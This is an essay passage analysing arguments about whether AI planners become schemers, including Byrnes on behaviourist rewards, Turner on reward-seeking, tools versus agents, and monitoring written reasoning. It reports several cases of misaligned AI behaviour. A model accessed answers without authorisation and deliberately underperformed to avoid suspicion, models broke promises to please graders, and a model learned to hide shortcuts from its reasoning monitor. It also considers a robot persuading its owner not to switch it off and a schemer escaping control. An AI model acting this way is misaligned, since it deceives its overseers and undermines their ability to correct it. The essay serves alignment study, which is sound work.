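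A habit learner's mistakes tend to stay closer to its training than a planner's, as when beavers plastered a loudspeaker with mud. They can still be serious. A robot carrying hot coffee along its usual route may walk into a child. A habit learner can also learn a harmful trick, but usually only by stumbling on it during training and being rewarded for it, which gives developers a chance to notice. A planner may come up with the trick on its first attempt, long after training has ended.

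### How far ahead a planner has to look

The second step is right that a planner needs some way to rank outcomes, but the ranking can be very narrow. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes an example from Holden Karnofsky, then a charity researcher. Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. That is planning by simulation, but tricking a driver into following its advice wouldn't improve a route's score. AlphaZero can't plan to distract its opponent either, because its model of the world contains only the board.

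Developers can also limit how far ahead an evaluator looks. If each step multiplies the value of a later reward by 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.00003 of its full value. The planner would give up one unit of reward now only to gain at least 38,000 or so units 100 steps later, so it would rarely have reason to gather money or power for later use.

However, such a planner can't run a year-long project by itself. One proposed remedy is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, in which the AI learns to do well only on short tasks, while people judge whether each step makes sense in the long run. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the 2020 essay on transformers, rejects MONA mainly because he expects it to make AI less capable. That is a serious objection if a competitor will build the more capable system anyway, but in making it, Byrnes accepts that a planner doesn't have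 to care about the distant future.

Limits on which actions an AI may take are harder to get right. If a rule forbids a robot to resist its off switch but its evaluator still rates being switched off as bad, its best remaining plan may be to persuade its owner not to press the switch. If that plan is also ruled out, the robot may choose the next-best one.

The fourth step is therefore the weakest. Planning doesn't force an AI to rank distant futures, and we can't learn much about which rankings training will produce by counting all the possible ones, since nobody picks an AI's values at random. The danger is greater if companies want AIs to pursue long-term results without supervision, as many do.

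### Whether current models are mostly habits

People who accept this argument sometimes add that it doesn't yet apply, because current AIs consist mostly of learned habits and plan only weakly. On this view, developers can for now get roughly the behaviour they want by training for it directly.

This is a poor description of how the models of 2026 reason, given the software tasks and proofs they complete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, the model had to predict how an overseer would react to each solution.

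But a model can plan well within one task without pursuing the same goal in the next. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls current misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly centred on doing well in training and evaluations. The claim about habits therefore describes the models' goals better than their reasoning, and it is becoming less accurate for both.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

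Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that the usual kinds of reward will eventually make a capable planner deceptive. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does and what happens in the world, whether or not the AI plans. He is mainly thinking of a future AI that learns a world model and plans with it, as he believes the brain does.

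A game score is a behaviourist reward in this sense, and so is a rating from a network trained to recognise good answers. A reward for curiosity isn't, because it depends on what the AI had already learned.

Punishing an AI for stealing looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose an AI has 100 chances to steal something worth 1 point. Its overseers would notice 95 of the thefts and deduct 10 points for each.

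| Rule | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always steal | −945 |
| Never steal | 0 |
| Steal only when nobody will notice | 5 |

Punishment makes honesty far more rewarding than indiscriminate theft, but careful theft is still slightly more rewarding than honesty. Byrnes expects the AI to learn this difference during training and begin to *scheme*, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible. A copy of the AI that escaped onto the internet could help with almost any rewarded task, for example by buying computing power or hiring people.

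One of the eight objections Byrnes answers is that developers can set traps and punish the AI whenever it falls for one. He replies that the AI would just get better at recognising traps. Similarly, a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the front door is open.

This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him. Training shapes an AI's wishes as well as testing them, so early punishment might prevent the wish to be free from developing.

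Another objection is that a network is more likely to learn "follow the rules" than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", because the first is simpler. Byrnes points out that a game-playing network can easily learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. But a Pac-Man player meets blue ghosts constantly. An AI that starts out fairly honest under good supervision would commit few undetected thefts, so the exception would get little reinforcement unless the AI worked it out by planning.

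Byrnes concedes that supervision by AI assistants that improve along with the AI in training might stop that AI from drifting very far. But the assistants would still miss some misbehaviour, and they might be scheming themselves. He also doubts that developers can keep an AI too ignorant to scheme while leaving it capable enough to protect the world from other AIs.

Companies have trained models on human ratings for years without making them want to launch coups. Byrnes says this doesn't refute his argument, because such training only lightly adjusts a model that got most of its abilities from predicting text. Rewarding models for correct answers to problems is closer to what he fears, and he notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. Companies have good reasons to fix obvious lies, but doing so won't help with an AI that waits to misbehave until it can avoid detection.

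Byrnes admits that his positive argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't usually find the best possible policy. He makes a strong case that behaviour alone can't distinguish an honest AI from a careful schemer, but the case that training will produce the schemer is weaker.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Byrnes leaves open whether the AI would want reward itself or something it had learned to want through reward, such as writing good scientific papers. Researchers have argued about this since Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022.

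Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever calculations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But its training has made it care about rubbish, so it has no particular reason to press the button itself.

A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, but most people don't make that their aim. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching the only red object in the room, training selects as strongly for an interest in red things as for an interest in reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly.

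Even with that limit, the training method doesn't determine what a network learns. A reply in the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network without memory learns to choose the left lever and keeps choosing it after the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever. A network trained the same way, but with a memory of its past rewards, might try the left lever about five times and then switch, even though its weights no longer change. Model-free training has produced a network that tracks where the reward is, much as it produced a planner in Sokoban.

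This result shows that a trained network can pursue reward in a new situation, but it doesn't show whether the network pursues reward for its own sake. The task in this game is to get the reward, so a network aiming to do the task would make the same choices as one aiming for reward itself.

AlphaZero is the contested case because it combines a trained network with a search. Its reward is the result of the game. Gwern argues that if the network overrates capturing pieces, a long enough search will correct the mistake by reaching positions where the rules decide the winner. On this view, the whole program aims at reward, and the network just stores approximate answers to save time. Turner replies that the search gets most of its guidance from the network's estimates, so the program pursues whatever the network has learned to value, which could be winning or something that used to go with winning.

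Each of them is right about some positions. Two moves before checkmate, the search can find the actual result, but in the opening it almost never reaches the end of the game and depends on the network. More search makes Gwern's description more accurate.

But even then, AlphaZero only aims to win the current game. It can't plan to change the number that its training program records, because nothing in its model represents that program. An agent can seek the reward signal itself only if it models, at least roughly, how its training works.

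Language models do have such an idea, because they have read about AI training. Højmark and colleagues tested what difference this makes, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the *grader*, the automated process that scores answers, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

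| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 other coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader. Choices between users' and developers' preferences changed comparatively little.

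This is good evidence against the view that reward training never teaches a model to care about its graders. It isn't evidence of scheming, since the later version usually kept its promise when it believed honesty would score well. The experiment also can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models understand the idea of reward before reward training begins.

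A model's training score may not be enough to identify its motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of AI that could all score very well. One wants reward or something close to it. Another has a long-term aim and behaves well in training to gain influence later. The third has a collection of narrower motives that each work in certain situations.

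The patchwork is the closest of the three to a habit learner. The essay argues that it's likely to lose out to a general aim when training keeps presenting new situations, because a general aim also works where no narrow motive applies yet. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later piece by the same author, adds the caveat that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives. This is a large omission for planners, because an AI that can think through its options may also reflect on its motives.

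### Systems built only to predict

If agents are dangerous, one solution might be to build AIs that only answer questions. Karnofsky called these *tools*. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, instead of carrying it out as an agent would.

Gwern argues that AI agents will outcompete AI tools, partly for economic reasons. People want to reach their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Human approval also takes time. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. As the AI improves, the person also becomes less able to catch its mistakes.

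The second reason is that choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can look for the examples it would learn most from, run an experiment or spend longer on a difficult question. The original AlphaGo began by predicting human moves, but it became superhuman by playing games and learning from the results. Gwern adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by only answering questions.

The economic prediction has held up well, since companies now sell AI agents that write and run software. The argument about learning is a weaker reason for alarm, because Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine. That choice may help the network classify the image, but it doesn't give the network a goal in the outside world. A system could make many such choices while a person still makes every decision outside the computer.

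A predictor may also contain a planner that nobody meant to build. Gwern thought this risk was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. A system that predicts what a determined person would do next has to represent that person's plans in some way. If a program carries out the predicted actions, the predictor becomes part of an agent.

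### Reading the plan before the agent acts

Planning also gives overseers something to inspect before a system acts, because a planner has to represent its options first. A habit learner may give no sign of what it will do until it acts. Researchers have read the Sokoban network's planned route from its activations and changed that route, and language models often write their plans in ordinary words.

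Richens and colleagues suggest extracting an agent's world model from its choices as a safety check. This could reveal dangerous mistakes, such as a robot's prediction that a fragile door can survive a hard push. We would learn less about the robot's aims. The extracted model might include how to disable a camera, but a robot that protects the camera needs that information too.

A model's written reasoning comes closer to revealing its aims, but it is incomplete. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions from the o3 run wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of cases but acted to please them in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of cases, they tried to please the grader without writing about it.

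Training can make this problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

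If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. So the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

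The result is also discouraging for one possible answer to Byrnes. If rewards based on outward behaviour can't detect a schemer, developers might base rewards on the AI's thoughts instead, which Byrnes believes is a little like how human social instincts work. The training in Google's example was a crude version of this, and it seems to have taught the model to write less about what it was doing.

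Byrnes recommends using traps to check an AI but not relying on them to shape its goals, and the same advice seems right for written plans. Developers can read the plans to find problems, as long as the reward doesn't depend on what the plans say. If they find a bad plan, they then have to work out what in the model's training led to it and change that, because they can't penalise the model for writing it.
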